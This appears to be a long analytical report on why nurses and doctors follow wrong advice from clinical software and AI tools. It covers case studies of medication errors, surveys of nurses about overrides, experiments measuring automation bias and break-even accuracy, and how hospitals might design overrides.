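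Fear may also have played a part. The analysis mentions a culture that may have discouraged staff from questioning authority and the computer, but this tentative statement is weak evidence. An investigator would want to know what happened the last time a nurse temporarily assigned to that floor delayed a dose.

Belief is the explanation that fits best. The scan only compared the tablets with the order, so it repeated the error, but it looked like confirmation. The idea of a research programme also gave Levitt a reason for the odd dose. When Wachter asked what she was thinking as Garcia swallowed the tablets, Levitt said she had thought "what a good kid he is" for taking them all, and then started crying. This suggests her doubt had gone by then. A nurse who still thought the dose was wrong would more likely remember being afraid for the patient.

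The remedy for Levitt's part in the error is therefore a check that does not rely on the order, such as the drug's usual maximum dose printed where the nurse prepares it, and someone to call who is not also running the ward. Telling nurses that computers make mistakes would have helped less, because Levitt had already suspected a mistake.

### Adam Hart and the sepsis alert

Adam Hart refused to follow the software. His case is useful because it shows what a nurse who disagrees has to get past.

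Hart works at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Nevada. A few years ago, according to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, an elderly woman arrived in the emergency department with dangerously low blood pressure, and the hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. The charge nurse, who was directing the other nurses, told Hart to start intravenous fluids. The hospital's protocol called for a large dose, given immediately, according to Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back*. Hart then noticed a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone. Her kidneys could not clear the extra fluid, and he warned that it might end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. He refused, they argued, and a doctor who overheard them instead ordered dopamine, which raises blood pressure without adding fluid.

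The alert may have been correct, since low blood pressure is a sign of sepsis. If Hart was right about the danger, a more accurate sepsis score would not have fixed the problem, because the fault was in a protocol that went straight from the alert to fluids with no effective exception for dialysis patients.

The charge nurse followed the output, but the magazine does not include the charge nurse's account. Perhaps the charge nurse thought fluids were best for this patient, or felt the protocol left no choice. An investigator could distinguish these by asking what the charge nurse would have ordered for the same woman, with the same catheter, if no alert had fired. The charge nurse gave the alert as the reason after Hart had pointed out the catheter, which suggests that the charge nurse was following the protocol rather than judging what was best for the patient.

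Hart did not believe the software. Permission was partly an obstacle, because he could decline to give the fluids but could not order the dopamine. The patient got a better treatment because a doctor happened to be within earshot. Hart also had little time to argue, because low blood pressure needs quick treatment. And he had to defy a superior face to face. The magazine reports that his objection "landed, at least in the moment, as defiance". Hart was experienced and held out, but a first-year nurse might well have given the fluids.

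What happened to Hart afterwards would be the crucial evidence on fear. Scientific American reports no punishment, and the hospital would not comment on a specific case. Its spokesperson said it views AI as a tool that "supports, not supersedes" the judgement of its staff. An investigator can check this policy statement by reading the protocol to see whether it contains an exception and who may invoke it.

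The remedy is to write the exception into the protocol and let any nurse pause the treatment while a named doctor comes to look, so that staff follow a procedure instead of relying on a chance encounter.

A second American nurse, Melissa Beebe, also faced the permission problem. A cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California, she was sure that a sepsis alert was wrong because it ignored her patient's leukaemia. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI* reports that hospital rules required nurses to follow the protocol once the system had flagged a patient, and that she needed a doctor's approval to override it. Beebe's beliefs did not need correcting, so the remedy in her case depends on how quickly a doctor can give that approval, and on whether a nurse who asks for it and turns out to be mistaken gets into trouble.

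### Five doses of a blood thinner

The best-documented of the three cases comes from England. HSIB's *Weight-based medication errors in children* describes the care of Felicity, a four-year-old girl who had a serious heart condition and had recently had a stroke and bleeding in the brain. Doctors then found a clot in her leg and agreed to treat it with dalteparin, a blood thinner, at 100 units per kilogram twice a day. She weighed 15.2 kg, so each dose was 1,520 units, which a junior doctor sensibly rounded down to 1,500.

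The prescribing software had come from the adult wards. The doctor picked a 15,000-unit syringe from an adult list, and the software filled in 15,000 as the dose. He meant to change it to 1,500 but forgot. No alert appeared, because the hospital had not set one up for this drug. The software had a dose calculator, but it needed the child's weight, which nobody had entered. The doctor had never heard of anyone using the calculator.

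He also typed "as per discussion with haematology" in a comment box, because nurses often queried doses and a doctor might not be on the ward at night to answer them. The discussion had taken place, but it was about the correct dose.

A pharmacist thought the dose looked high and checked the standard children's drug reference, but she noticed the "15" and not the number of zeros. She normally worked out the dose herself but did not on this busy Friday. Someone from the pharmacy apparently then rang the ward to say the dose was high but approved.

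Between Friday evening and Sunday evening, nurses gave the girl five doses, each ten times too large. Four nurses questioned the amount aloud, and one called it a "whacking" dose. In two of the checks, nurses consulted the drug reference, which showed that the dose was out of range. Each time, a colleague pointed to the comment about haematology or the pharmacy's approval, and the nurses gave the dose.

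An eighth nurse caught the error during Sunday's night shift. While preparing dalteparin for another child, she noticed that Felicity's box had a purple band, whereas the ward's usual boxes had orange ones. Felicity later vomited blood. The nurse thought about these two facts during her break, looked up the plan in the paper notes, worked out the dose and told a doctor, who stopped the next injection. A scan showed a new brain bleed. Felicity's family told investigators that she has been unable to walk or speak since this hospital stay.

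The investigator's test gives a fairly clear result here.

The eighth nurse had the same role as the others and got the drug stopped within hours of becoming suspicious, so a lack of permission does not explain the five doses.

Fatigue and time pressure contributed. The two nurses who gave the first dose were near the end of a 12-hour shift that they said left them "shattered". On some shifts there were only two registered nurses, and they could not both leave the patients to check a medicine together. Staff told HSIB that challenging a prescription took time and could delay treatment. Several of them did look the drug up, but this did not settle the matter because, in their experience, very sick children often received doses outside the published range. An email between doctors contained the figure that would have settled it, 100 units per kilogram, but the nurses had not received that email.

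As for fear, HSIB's human factors specialist reviewed the interviews and found no unwillingness to challenge others. This is more convincing than a general assurance from staff, because the timeline records them repeatedly challenging the dose. However, they were challenging each other, and one nurse said it would not be common practice to question the haematologist, because nurses train to deliver the care plan. That is deference to expertise, which is hard to tell from fear in an interview. A good way to separate the two is to ask the nurse what she thinks would have happened if she had phoned the haematologist at ten on Saturday night. Fear played a part if she says he would have been annoyed, whereas she believed the dose was right if she says he would have confirmed it.

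The remaining explanation is that the nurses came to believe the dose was right. This is easy to overlook because they doubted it at first and then talked themselves out of the doubt. One told investigators that they all knew it was high "but had a legitimate reason for it". The specialist says the choice that weekend was between believing that the dose was unusual but approved by the experts, and believing that the doctor, the pharmacist and the haematologist had all made a mistake. The first was easier to imagine. After the first injection, it was also reassuring that someone had given the dose before.

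Seven checks in a row failed because they all relied on the same prescription and comment. The eighth nurse saw the box and the blood before she saw the comment, so her suspicion came from evidence the prescription had not influenced.

These nurses did speak up, so they needed something to check the prescription against, not encouragement to speak up. A second checker should calculate the dose from the child's weight and the written plan before reading the prescription, so the plan has to be where nurses can find it. The comment box should give the agreed dose per kilogram, which a nurse can check, instead of a statement that someone has discussed the dose. For the doctor, the remedy is to change the software so that it requires a weight and does not offer an adult dose for a child. HSIB asked England's health research funder to consider studying how second checks work, and the funder said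 it would put the idea through its usual commissioning process.

The ward also kept a paper log of problems with the prescribing system, but its staff could not remember any improvement that came of it. Clinical Services Journal's *Review highlights ongoing risk of harm linked to electronic patient record systems* reports that HSIB's successor found the same pattern elsewhere. Across its investigations from 2018 to 2025, staff described few routes for raising concerns about record systems and little action when they did. Staff can stop objecting simply because nothing changes, even if nobody punishes them for it.

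### What nurses report about overrides

Case reports cannot show how common each explanation is. Surveys might, but the best-known one deals almost entirely with whether staff are permitted to override the software. National Nurses United, the largest American union of registered nurses, surveyed its members between January and March 2024 and received more than 2,300 responses. Among nurses whose hospitals use a score to predict a patient's outcome, complications or readiness for discharge, 40% said they could not modify the score to reflect their own judgement. Where devices record images or sound to assess pain, wounds and similar conditions, 29% said they could not change what the software had entered.

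These figures show that the problem exists, but they are poor estimates of its size. The union was campaigning at the time for a pause in the use of AI in health care, and nurses with a grievance had more reason to reply. The union represents 225,000 nurses, according to Fierce Healthcare's *National Nurses United pushes back against deployment of 'unproven' AI in healthcare*, so the respondents amount to about 1% of that number. In its announcement, the union did not state how many nurses the 40% and 29% figures are based on.

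Fierce Healthcare writes that the 40% "cannot override" the prediction, but the union says they are unable to modify scores. A nurse who cannot change a risk score may still be free to ignore it. Hospitals also have a good reason to lock the score, because an edited score no longer shows what the model calculated, and the hospital could not later count the model's errors. A better design would add a box beside the score where the nurse can record her disagreement. A wrong pain or wound entry is more serious, because colleagues will read it as a description of the patient, so the 29% is arguably more worrying than the 40%.

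Half of the respondents said their employer uses software to rate how ill patients are and so how much nursing they need. Of these, 69% said its ratings did not match their own. Nobody checked whose ratings were right, so this does not show that the software was wrong.

Hospitals tend to answer such complaints by saying that clinicians remain in charge. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente in California, told Scientific American that about half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false, but that policy requires bedside staff to assess every one. Kaiser replied that its tools support clinicians, that care teams make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors the systems rigorously. Both accounts can be true, because staff may be free to decide on treatment but still have to leave another patient to check an alert.

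UC Davis gave a more concrete answer about BioButton, a chest sensor that alerted nurses to changes in vital signs. Beebe, who is also a union representative there, had found the alerts vague and felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital said it had tried the device alongside its existing monitors and decided not to adopt it because the alerts offered no clear advantage. It did eventually act on the same weakness that nurses had complained of, which is relevant to what happens to people who object.

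*AI Comes for Nursing* (Wells and Park, 2026) opens with a nurse called Susan who spends a week looking for someone able to override the software that schedules her shifts, and finds nobody. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, published the report in November 2026. Susan is a fictional composite of what real nurses described. The report draws on focus groups, which can reveal that a problem exists but not how often it occurs, and Susan's problem concerns a rota, not a treatment. Still, her case adds a variant of the permission explanation: an override may exist on paper, but no one on the ward knows who is allowed to use it. An investigator can test for this by asking three people on a night shift whom they would call.

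Wells and Park also argue that hospitals often expect nurses to use untested tools without guidance on who is responsible when a tool is wrong. They cite the union's survey and Scientific American's reporting as evidence, so their report does not independently confirm either.

*AI is making hospital nursing professionals feel watched* (Diaz, 2026) reported in September that 65% of hospital nursing staff in a separate survey said their behaviour was tracked. Tracking could plausibly make staff more afraid to override software, but this figure concerns only surveillance. Testing that link would require asking staff directly about overrides.

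### Lower trust and frequent acceptance

An experiment can remove some of the four explanations by design. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports an experiment with 59 nurses and nine doctors recruited through an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases with a diagnosis and recommendation from an AI. Ten of the recommendations were correct and 11 were deliberately wrong. Participants accepted or rejected each recommendation and rated it from 1 to 7 on how much they trusted it, how transparent it seemed and how likely they were to act on it. Only after responding did they learn whether the advice was correct, gaining ten points for a right decision and losing ten for a wrong one. The researchers averaged the three ratings into one trust score.

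Participants trusted wrong advice less than correct advice, by about 0.8 points on the seven-point scale after adjustment for other factors. They still accepted wrong advice in half of cases (374 of 748). They also rejected about one in six correct recommendations, although that figure includes some cases in which they ran out of time to answer.

Hospitals need to measure what staff do as well as what they say they think, because the two can differ. These participants reported less trust in the wrong recommendations, which would have reassured managers who saw only the ratings, but they still followed half of the wrong advice.

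Fear is unlikely to have made participants accept advice they distrusted, because no superior, patient or employer was watching. They were allowed to reject the advice, which took one click, and they lost points for accepting wrong advice. Time pressure probably mattered little, since participants with 45 seconds per case accepted 51% of the wrong advice and those with no limit accepted 49%, though the two groups saw different cases.

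The result also does not show that anyone accepted advice they thought was wrong. Suppose ten nurses see the same bad recommendation. Five find it convincing, give it a 5 for trust and accept it. The other five find it dubious, give it a 3 and reject it. The average trust is 4, lower than good advice would get, and half the group has accepted the recommendation, but every nurse acted on their own judgement. Choudhury and colleagues also caution that the averages do not establish that individuals recognised an error before accepting it. To find out, researchers would have to compare each person's trust in a particular recommendation with their decision about it.

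The 50% is also a poor guide to how often clinicians follow wrong advice at work because nurses do not ordinarily make this kind of diagnosis, nobody verified the participants' credentials, and few hospitals would keep software that was wrong more than half the time. Larger experiments give better estimates. But the pilot does show that staff may accept a great deal of wrong advice even when they can override it instantly, safely and without penalty. A hospital that removes every penalty for disagreeing will therefore still have to help its staff recognise when to disagree.

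## Measuring how often clinicians follow wrong advice

A clinician whose answer matches wrong advice might have given that answer anyway. To measure how much harm the advice did, researchers need to know what the clinician would have decided without it. The pilot in which nurses and doctors accepted half of the wrong recommendations could not show this, because nobody answered a case before seeing the advice.

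In the standard experiment, clinicians judge the same cases under three conditions: no advice, right advice and wrong advice. Researchers rotate the cases so that each appears in every condition, because the cases with wrong advice might otherwise be harder. In a common variant, each clinician judges a case alone, then sees the advice and gives a final answer. This shows who changed their mind, but people sometimes change an answer on a second look regardless of the advice.

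### Three measures of over-reliance

Suppose clinicians see wrong advice on 100 cases. They would have got 70 right without it but get 40 right with it. Researchers can describe this result in three ways.

The share of wrong advice accepted is the proportion of final answers that match the advice when the advice is wrong. If clinicians receive wrong advice in 100 cases and their final answers match it in 50, the share is 50%. But if they gave up a right answer in only 30 of those cases, and would have made the same mistake without the advice in the other 20, the advice caused only 30 of the 50 errors.

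The share of correct first judgements reversed measures how often clinicians abandon a correct answer after receiving wrong advice. It includes only cases in which the clinician was right at first and the advice was wrong. Here, clinicians reversed 30 of 70 such judgements, or 43%.

The accuracy lost against no advice is 70 minus 40, or 30 percentage points. This measure is the closest to what happens to patients.

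Published figures are easy to misread because researchers divide by different totals. If the software was wrong in 100 of 1,000 cases, and clinicians were right at first in 70 of those but switched to the wrong advice in 30, the reversal rate is 43% of the 70 cases but only 3% of all decisions. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) credits the proposal to count reversals to a 2012 review of decision support by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, and says that the review found rates of 6% to 11%. It compares that range with its own result of 7% of all decisions. This doesn't mean that clinicians resist wrong advice 93% of the time, because the total includes decisions where the advice was right.

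### Break-even accuracy

Let *a* be the share of cases in which the software is right, *g* the gain in accuracy from right advice and *l* the loss from wrong advice, both measured against no advice. Clinicians gain *g* in a share *a* of cases and lose *l* in the rest, so the net effect is:

*a·g − (1 − a)·l*

The gains and losses cancel out when *a·g* equals *(1 − a)·l*, which gives a break-even accuracy of:

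*l / (g + l)*

Software less accurate than this makes its users worse on average.

In an invented example, clinicians are right 70% of the time alone, 85% with right advice and 40% with wrong advice. Right advice adds 15 points and wrong advice takes away 30, so the software breaks even when it is right 67% of the time (30 ÷ 45). If it is right 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 10.5 points (13.5 gained minus 3 lost). Among 1,000 patients, 135 would get a right answer that their clinician would otherwise have missed, and 30 others would get a wrong answer that their clinician would otherwise have avoided. The net gain of 105 right answers does not show these 30 patients.

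The formula treats all errors as equally bad, which is rarely true. Roughly one in five alerts from Epic's newer sepsis score is right. With the gain and loss from the example, alerts that accurate do more good than harm only if catching one case of sepsis outweighs eight unnecessary treatments. Many doctors would accept that trade-off for a course of antibiotics, but perhaps not for a large dose of fluid in a dialysis patient.

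The formula also depends on clinicians' unaided skill staying the same. Sánchez describes a study of four Polish endoscopy centres that began using AI to spot adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In colonoscopies done without the AI, experienced doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the centres introduced it and 22.4% in the three months after. This before-and-after comparison is weak evidence that skill faded, since the mix of patients may have changed. But if skill does fade, a comparison with today's unaided doctors will overstate the software's benefit, because some of that benefit only replaces skill that the software eroded.

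### An early experiment with all three conditions

In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017) tested 120 Australian medical students in the last two years of their degree. Each student entered prescriptions for nine invented patients in a mock prescribing system, and each patient's list included one medicine that was dangerous for that patient. For three patients, the software gave no alerts. For another three, it warned about the dangerous medicine. For the remaining three, it warned against a safe medicine instead of the dangerous one. The researchers told the students that the alerts were occasionally wrong and instructed them to always check the built-in drug reference.

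Without alerting software, the students missed the dangerous medicine in 49.1% of scenarios. With the software, they missed it in 8.3% of scenarios when it warned them and 77.8% when it failed to. Warnings therefore reduced the miss rate by 40.8 percentage points, while failures to warn raised it by 28.7. At these rates, the software reduces misses overall only if it warns about the dangerous medicine in more than about 41% of such scenarios.

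That figure covers only omission errors. The students also made commission errors, leaving out the safe medicine in 64.3% of the scenarios with a false alarm, compared with 7.4% when there were no alerts. Counting both kinds of error equally raises the break-even accuracy to 67%. Some of the unsafe medicines they missed could have killed a patient, so omission errors should probably count for more, which would put a fair figure between 41% and 67%.

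### Two experiments without an unaided baseline

Sánchez calls a 2023 study by Dratsch and colleagues the clearest experimental estimate of automation bias. In it, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested grade, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, so that the radiologists would trust the product, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists graded 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

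These results cannot go into the formula. By Sánchez's account, every mammogram carried a suggestion, so the experiment did not measure how the radiologists would have done alone. The 60-point fall among the least experienced is the sum of the gain from correct advice and the loss from wrong advice. If they would have scored 70% unaided, wrong advice lowered their score by 50 points and the break-even accuracy is 84%. If they would have scored 50%, it lowered their score by 30 points and the break-even accuracy is 50%. The experiment shows that suggestions strongly influenced the radiologists, but not whether such software would help or harm overall.

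A smaller mammography study in the same review does have a baseline. Ten NHS readers read 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For the cancers that the AI missed, their median detection rate was 71% without the AI and 39% with it, so the absence of a prompt lowered the rate by 32 percentage points.

A randomised trial from summer 2025 has the same gap as the Dratsch study. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. Half of the doctors received error-free recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with planted errors for three of the six cases.

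The doctors given error-free advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given flawed advice scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 points after adjustment. Their first-choice diagnoses were right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases, respectively. Half of the flawed group's cases contained no planted error, so on the other half the difference, again between wrong advice and right advice, was probably about twice as large, or 28 points.

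The doctors in this trial had learned to distrust the model's output and chose when to consult it, but they were still misled, so hospitals that plan to rely on training should take the result seriously. But Sánchez points out that every participant had taken the training course. Untrained doctors might have done even worse, so the trial does not show that training is useless.

### Clinicians who gave up a right answer

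The most informative recent experiment is by Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*. They built an assistant that searches dermatology guidelines and a textbook, answers a question and shows the passages it used. Forty-six doctors working in dermatology, from 21 countries, each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. The doctors first answered each question alone, then saw the assistant's answer, judged whether each passage supported it, and kept or changed their own answer.

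The doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. In 48 decisions the doctor was initially right and the assistant was wrong, and the doctor switched to a wrong answer in 17 of these (35%). Wrong advice cannot explain the other six abandoned answers, because the assistant had agreed with the doctor.

The assistant was right in 87.5% of decisions, and its advice raised the doctors' score on those from 73% to 90%. When it was wrong, their score fell from 52% to 34%. From these counts, the break-even accuracy, above which the advice helps more than it harms, is about 53%, and the assistant was well above it. The doctors' lower unaided score on the second group (52% against 73%) suggests that the questions the assistant got wrong were also harder for people, so its mistakes came where doctors were least able to catch them.

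The passages seemed to make a large difference. Doctors gave up a right answer in 15 of the 23 decisions where they judged that at least one passage supported the assistant's wrong answer, and in 2 of the 25 where no passage seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the causation could be reversed, since a doctor who already finds an answer convincing may be more inclined to see support for it. But this fits what happened on Felicity's ward, where nurses dropped their doubts after reading a comment that seemed to justify the dose.

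Rosbach and colleagues studied a numerical task, estimating the percentage of cells in a tumour sample that are cancerous. Pathologists make this estimate because some genetic tests need a sample in which at least 25% of the cells are cancerous. The researchers asked 28 pathology staff to estimate the percentage for 20 images, and again two weeks later with a real AI's estimate on the screen. The AI was very accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors on the rest.

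In 67 of the 560 assisted decisions, the participant moved to the AI's side of the 25% line. This corrected an error in 29 decisions and created one in 38. Yet the estimates were closer to the truth on average with the AI. An estimate can become more accurate and still cross to the wrong side of the line. If a sample contains 24% cancer cells, changing an unaided estimate of 5% to an assisted estimate of 30% reduces the error from 19 points to 6 but puts the estimate on the wrong side. Researchers should therefore measure errors at the point where the treatment or test would change.

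The final estimates fell roughly halfway between the participants' own earlier figures and the AI's. This is anchoring, the pull of a number someone has already seen, and it was weaker but still present when the AI's figure was poor. One weakness of the study is that nobody made the second estimate without the AI. Experts disagree widely on this task, so some of the 38 reversals may be ordinary day-to-day variation.

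In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, Leroy, Lee and colleagues (2026) gave 21 clinicians four records each from real children. For two of the four, clinicians had software that underlined signs of autism and suggested a diagnosis. Clinicians still in training were right in 69% of cases when the software was right and in none when it was wrong. Fully trained clinicians were right in 56% of cases when the software was right and 67% when it was wrong.

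The percentages imply that only about ten of the 42 assisted decisions involved wrong advice, so the zero, though alarming, comes from very few decisions. Oddly, trained clinicians did better with wrong advice than with right advice, which suggests that chance or differences between the cases had a large effect. Overall accuracy was 57% with the software and 67% without it, a difference that chance could easily explain. The study supports a suspicion that trainees are more vulnerable but cannot show by how much. The finding that clinicians felt equally sure whether the software was right or wrong may be more useful, because asking them how sure they were would not have revealed the errors.

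### Low harm in a lung pathology trial

*A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a much more reassuring result. Eight pathologists at a hospital in Guangzhou each diagnosed the same 658 cases twice, once with AI and once without, at least four weeks apart. Their accuracy was 83.2% without AI and 91.7% with it. The pathologist was right without the AI but wrong with it in only 32 of 5,264 paired readings (0.6%), and had adopted a wrong AI prediction in only 12 of those.

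But the pathologists were not good at spotting the AI's mistakes. The prediction was wrong in 120 readings, and the final diagnosis matched it in 93 of them (77.5%). In 81 of the 93, the pathologist had also been wrong without the AI, so 77.5% greatly overstates the AI's influence. In the other 12, the pathologist had been right unaided and switched to the AI's wrong answer. Excluding the 81 from the 120 leaves at most 39 readings in which the pathologist had been right unaided, so the 12 reversals are at least 31% of those readings, close to the 35% in the dermatology experiment.

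The harm was low because the AI was seldom wrong. There is little sign that the pathologists resisted its wrong advice better than other clinicians did. If the AI became less accurate, for example after a hospital changed its slide scanner, its users would probably not catch most of the new errors.

### Clinicians who ignore right advice

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject an algorithm's advice even after learning that the algorithm is more accurate than people. Medical Economics reports that about three-quarters of studies on the subject have found this tendency, and that it is strongest among highly trained experts, including doctors.

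Küper, Lodde and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, found a similar result in 223 German dermatologists. The dermatologists rated 24 images of skin lesions on a scale from definitely benign to definitely malignant, then saw the AI's rating and could change their own. The researchers told them the AI was about 80% accurate, and it was right on 19 of the 24 images.

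When the dermatologists were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 85.6% of cases, giving up 82 right answers because of the wrong advice. They corrected only 10% of their wrong answers when the AI was right, leaving 1,245 uncorrected. Their final accuracy was about 65%, whereas copying the AI every time would have given them 79%.

The scoring somewhat exaggerates how much the dermatologists resisted the AI's advice, because an answer counted as right only if it lay clearly on the correct side of the scale. A dermatologist who moved from "probably benign" to "unsure" about a cancer got no credit. Even so, the dermatologists moved only about a tenth of the way towards the AI's rating on average, whereas the pathologists in Rosbach's study moved about half the way.

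The order of events may explain part of this difference. The dermatologists had just committed to an answer, but the pathologists saw the AI's figure before making their second estimate. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that clinicians defer more when they see the advice first. Order cannot be the whole explanation, because the doctors in Chanda's experiment had also committed to an answer and still adopted correct advice in 64% of the cases they had got wrong. Perhaps the passages gave them a reason to change their minds, which a mark on a scale does not.

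Under-use of good advice may also explain why GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors with access to it in the randomised trial mentioned earlier. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) suggested in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* that some of those doctors dismissed correct advice that contradicted their first impression, though Sánchez notes that the trial did not test this.

Four of the experiments report enough to estimate a break-even accuracy. These estimates count all errors equally.

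| Study | Share of advice that was wrong | Correct first judgements reversed by wrong advice | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lyell and colleagues | 50%, by design | Not measured | 41% to 67% |
| Chanda and colleagues | 12.5% | 35% | 53% |
| Guo and colleagues | 2.3% | At least 31% | 55% or lower |
| Küper and colleagues | 21% | 14% | About 70% |

The dermatologists in Küper's study gave up the fewest right answers, yet their software had the highest break-even accuracy. Right advice improved their accuracy by only 3 points and wrong advice reduced it by 7, so the software had to be right more than twice as often as it was wrong to raise their overall accuracy. A hospital that looked only at how often clinicians gave up right answers would think these dermatologists were using the software well. They avoided most of its mistakes, but it improved their accuracy by only about one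 point.

### How far the experiments apply to hospitals

The radiologists in the Dratsch study saw invented suggestions, and researchers planted the errors in the Pakistani trial. These errors may be more or less plausible than the ones that software actually makes. The studies by Chanda, Rosbach and Guo avoid this problem because they used working models and their natural mistakes, and they also found that clinicians gave up correct answers.

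The software in these experiments was also wrong far too often. Its advice was wrong 30% of the time in the main part of the Dratsch study and in half of the cases for the flawed group in Pakistan, and few hospitals would keep such a tool. High error rates certainly exaggerate the total harm, but they may understate how readily people follow a given piece of wrong advice. People who keep meeting errors can learn to check, and Lyell and colleagues cite research in which highly accurate automation made over-reliance more common. A hospital can partly correct for this by using the formula with the gain and loss from an experiment and its own software's accuracy, but it should still expect the loss per error to grow as the software improves.

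The participants' mistakes also could not harm a patient. They might have taken more care with real patients, and in a hospital they could have examined the patient, ordered another test or asked a colleague. But they also had no other patients waiting. It is hard to say which difference matters more.

Trials in real care are somewhat reassuring. Sánchez reviews a Swedish trial of 105,934 women, in which radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI support and 5.0 without it. Cancers found between screenings were no more common with the AI (1.55 per 1,000 against 1.76). The AI group would be unlikely to have done so well if the AI had been wrong as often as in the Dratsch study and radiologists had followed its wrong suggestions as often. However, the trial measured the net effect, so it does not show how radiologists responded when the AI was wrong.

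*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, another randomised trial in real care, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments. The researchers could do little better than guess which notes came from doctors who had the chatbot's help. They also found no significant difference in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans between doctors with and without it. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but notes that look alike on average could still include a few in which a doctor followed a bad suggestion.

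Most randomised trials of language models have used written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. That study tested spoken advice during live consultations with simulated patients, and it too reports a sign of over-reliance.

The experiments show that wrong advice makes clinicians abandon correct answers, across several specialties and kinds of software. They do not give a rate that a hospital can apply to its own staff. The share of correct first judgements that clinicians reversed ranges from 14% among the dermatologists in Küper's study to 35% among the doctors in Chanda's, and the studies' tasks and scoring differ too much to explain the gap.

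### Experience, workload and time pressure

Experience usually makes clinicians rely less on software, so wrong advice misleads them less often, but they also benefit less from correct advice. In the Dratsch study, the least experienced radiologists were 60 points less accurate when the advice was wrong than when it was right, compared with 37 points for the most experienced. Rosbach and colleagues also found that more experienced staff gave the AI's estimate less weight. In the lung trial, where the AI was nearly always right, junior pathologists gained 12.5 points from it and senior ones only 4.4.

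So whether junior staff benefit more than senior staff depends on the software's accuracy. Among Küper's dermatologists, the two effects roughly cancelled out. Those with up to five years' experience gained 0.7 points and the others gained 1.1, which is not a significant difference. A senior doctor's review does not guarantee that a system is safe, since even the most experienced radiologists graded fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

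Evidence that a heavier workload increases automation bias is weaker than people might assume. Lyell and colleagues interrupted students with a dose calculation in some scenarios, and gave them longer lists of medicines and more complicated histories in others. Neither change significantly affected how often the students followed wrong alerts or missed errors when the software gave no alert. The researchers had expected an effect because most earlier work outside medicine had linked automation bias to doing several tasks at once.

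They suggest that the complicated scenarios may not have been much harder, since students missed nearly half of the errors even in the simple ones. They also suggest that the half-finished order, still on the screen after an interruption, may have reminded students where they were. In Adelman's study of wrong-patient orders, by contrast, interruptions explained most of the errors. A half-finished order helps a doctor resume the task, but not much if the doctor returns to the wrong patient's chart. One experiment with students is not enough to conclude that a busy ward has no effect on over-reliance.

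Time pressure may make errors worse without making them more frequent. Rosbach and colleagues gave participants a ten-second countdown for half of the images. Participants made 19 reversals in 280 decisions both with and without the countdown. But the estimates in those reversals were off by an average of 28 points with the countdown and 19 points without it, and participants moved further towards the AI's figure when they had less time. With only 19 reversals in each condition, the difference in error size could be partly due to chance.

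Earlier studies of time pressure also conflict. Rosbach and colleagues cite one in which people relied more on automation when they were short of time and another in which they relied on it less. In the pilot with nurses and doctors, a 45-second limit made almost no difference to how much wrong advice they accepted. None of these experiments reproduces the pressure of a hospital shift, which comes more from a queue of patients than from a clock on the screen. A clinician can get to the next patient sooner by skipping the check altogether, but a participant with ten seconds for one image has no other use for that time.

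## Deciding which software decisions staff may override

Clinicians in the experiments abandoned correct answers to follow wrong advice from the software, and they also ignored advice that was correct. A hospital that lets staff override everything relies on them to recognise good advice, while one that blocks overrides relies on the software being right. Hospitals can decide whether to allow overrides separately for each rule, and even for different doses of the same drug.

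### From silent information to hard stops

The mildest option is to show information without interrupting anyone. *Addressing Alert Fatigue by Replacing a Burdensome Interruptive Alert* describes a project that replaced a pop-up about patients who needed COVID precautions with a passive display. A photograph in the chart's banner is also a passive display. Such displays cannot delay treatment, but a busy doctor may not see them.

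A soft stop interrupts users but lets them continue. In *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026) analysed 13.7 million infusions given at 90 institutions between 2014 and 2020. Staff overrode 92.9% of alerts at the pumps' soft limits. The researchers work for Baxter, a pump manufacturer, but such a high rate does not reflect well on the product.

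Some soft stops also require staff to give a reason. Barcode systems, for example, make a nurse choose or type an explanation before recording a medicine without a matching scan. Retyping a patient's details prevented more wrong-patient orders than clicking through an alert did. Giving a reason might help in the same way, but not if staff can pick the top item on a list without reading it.

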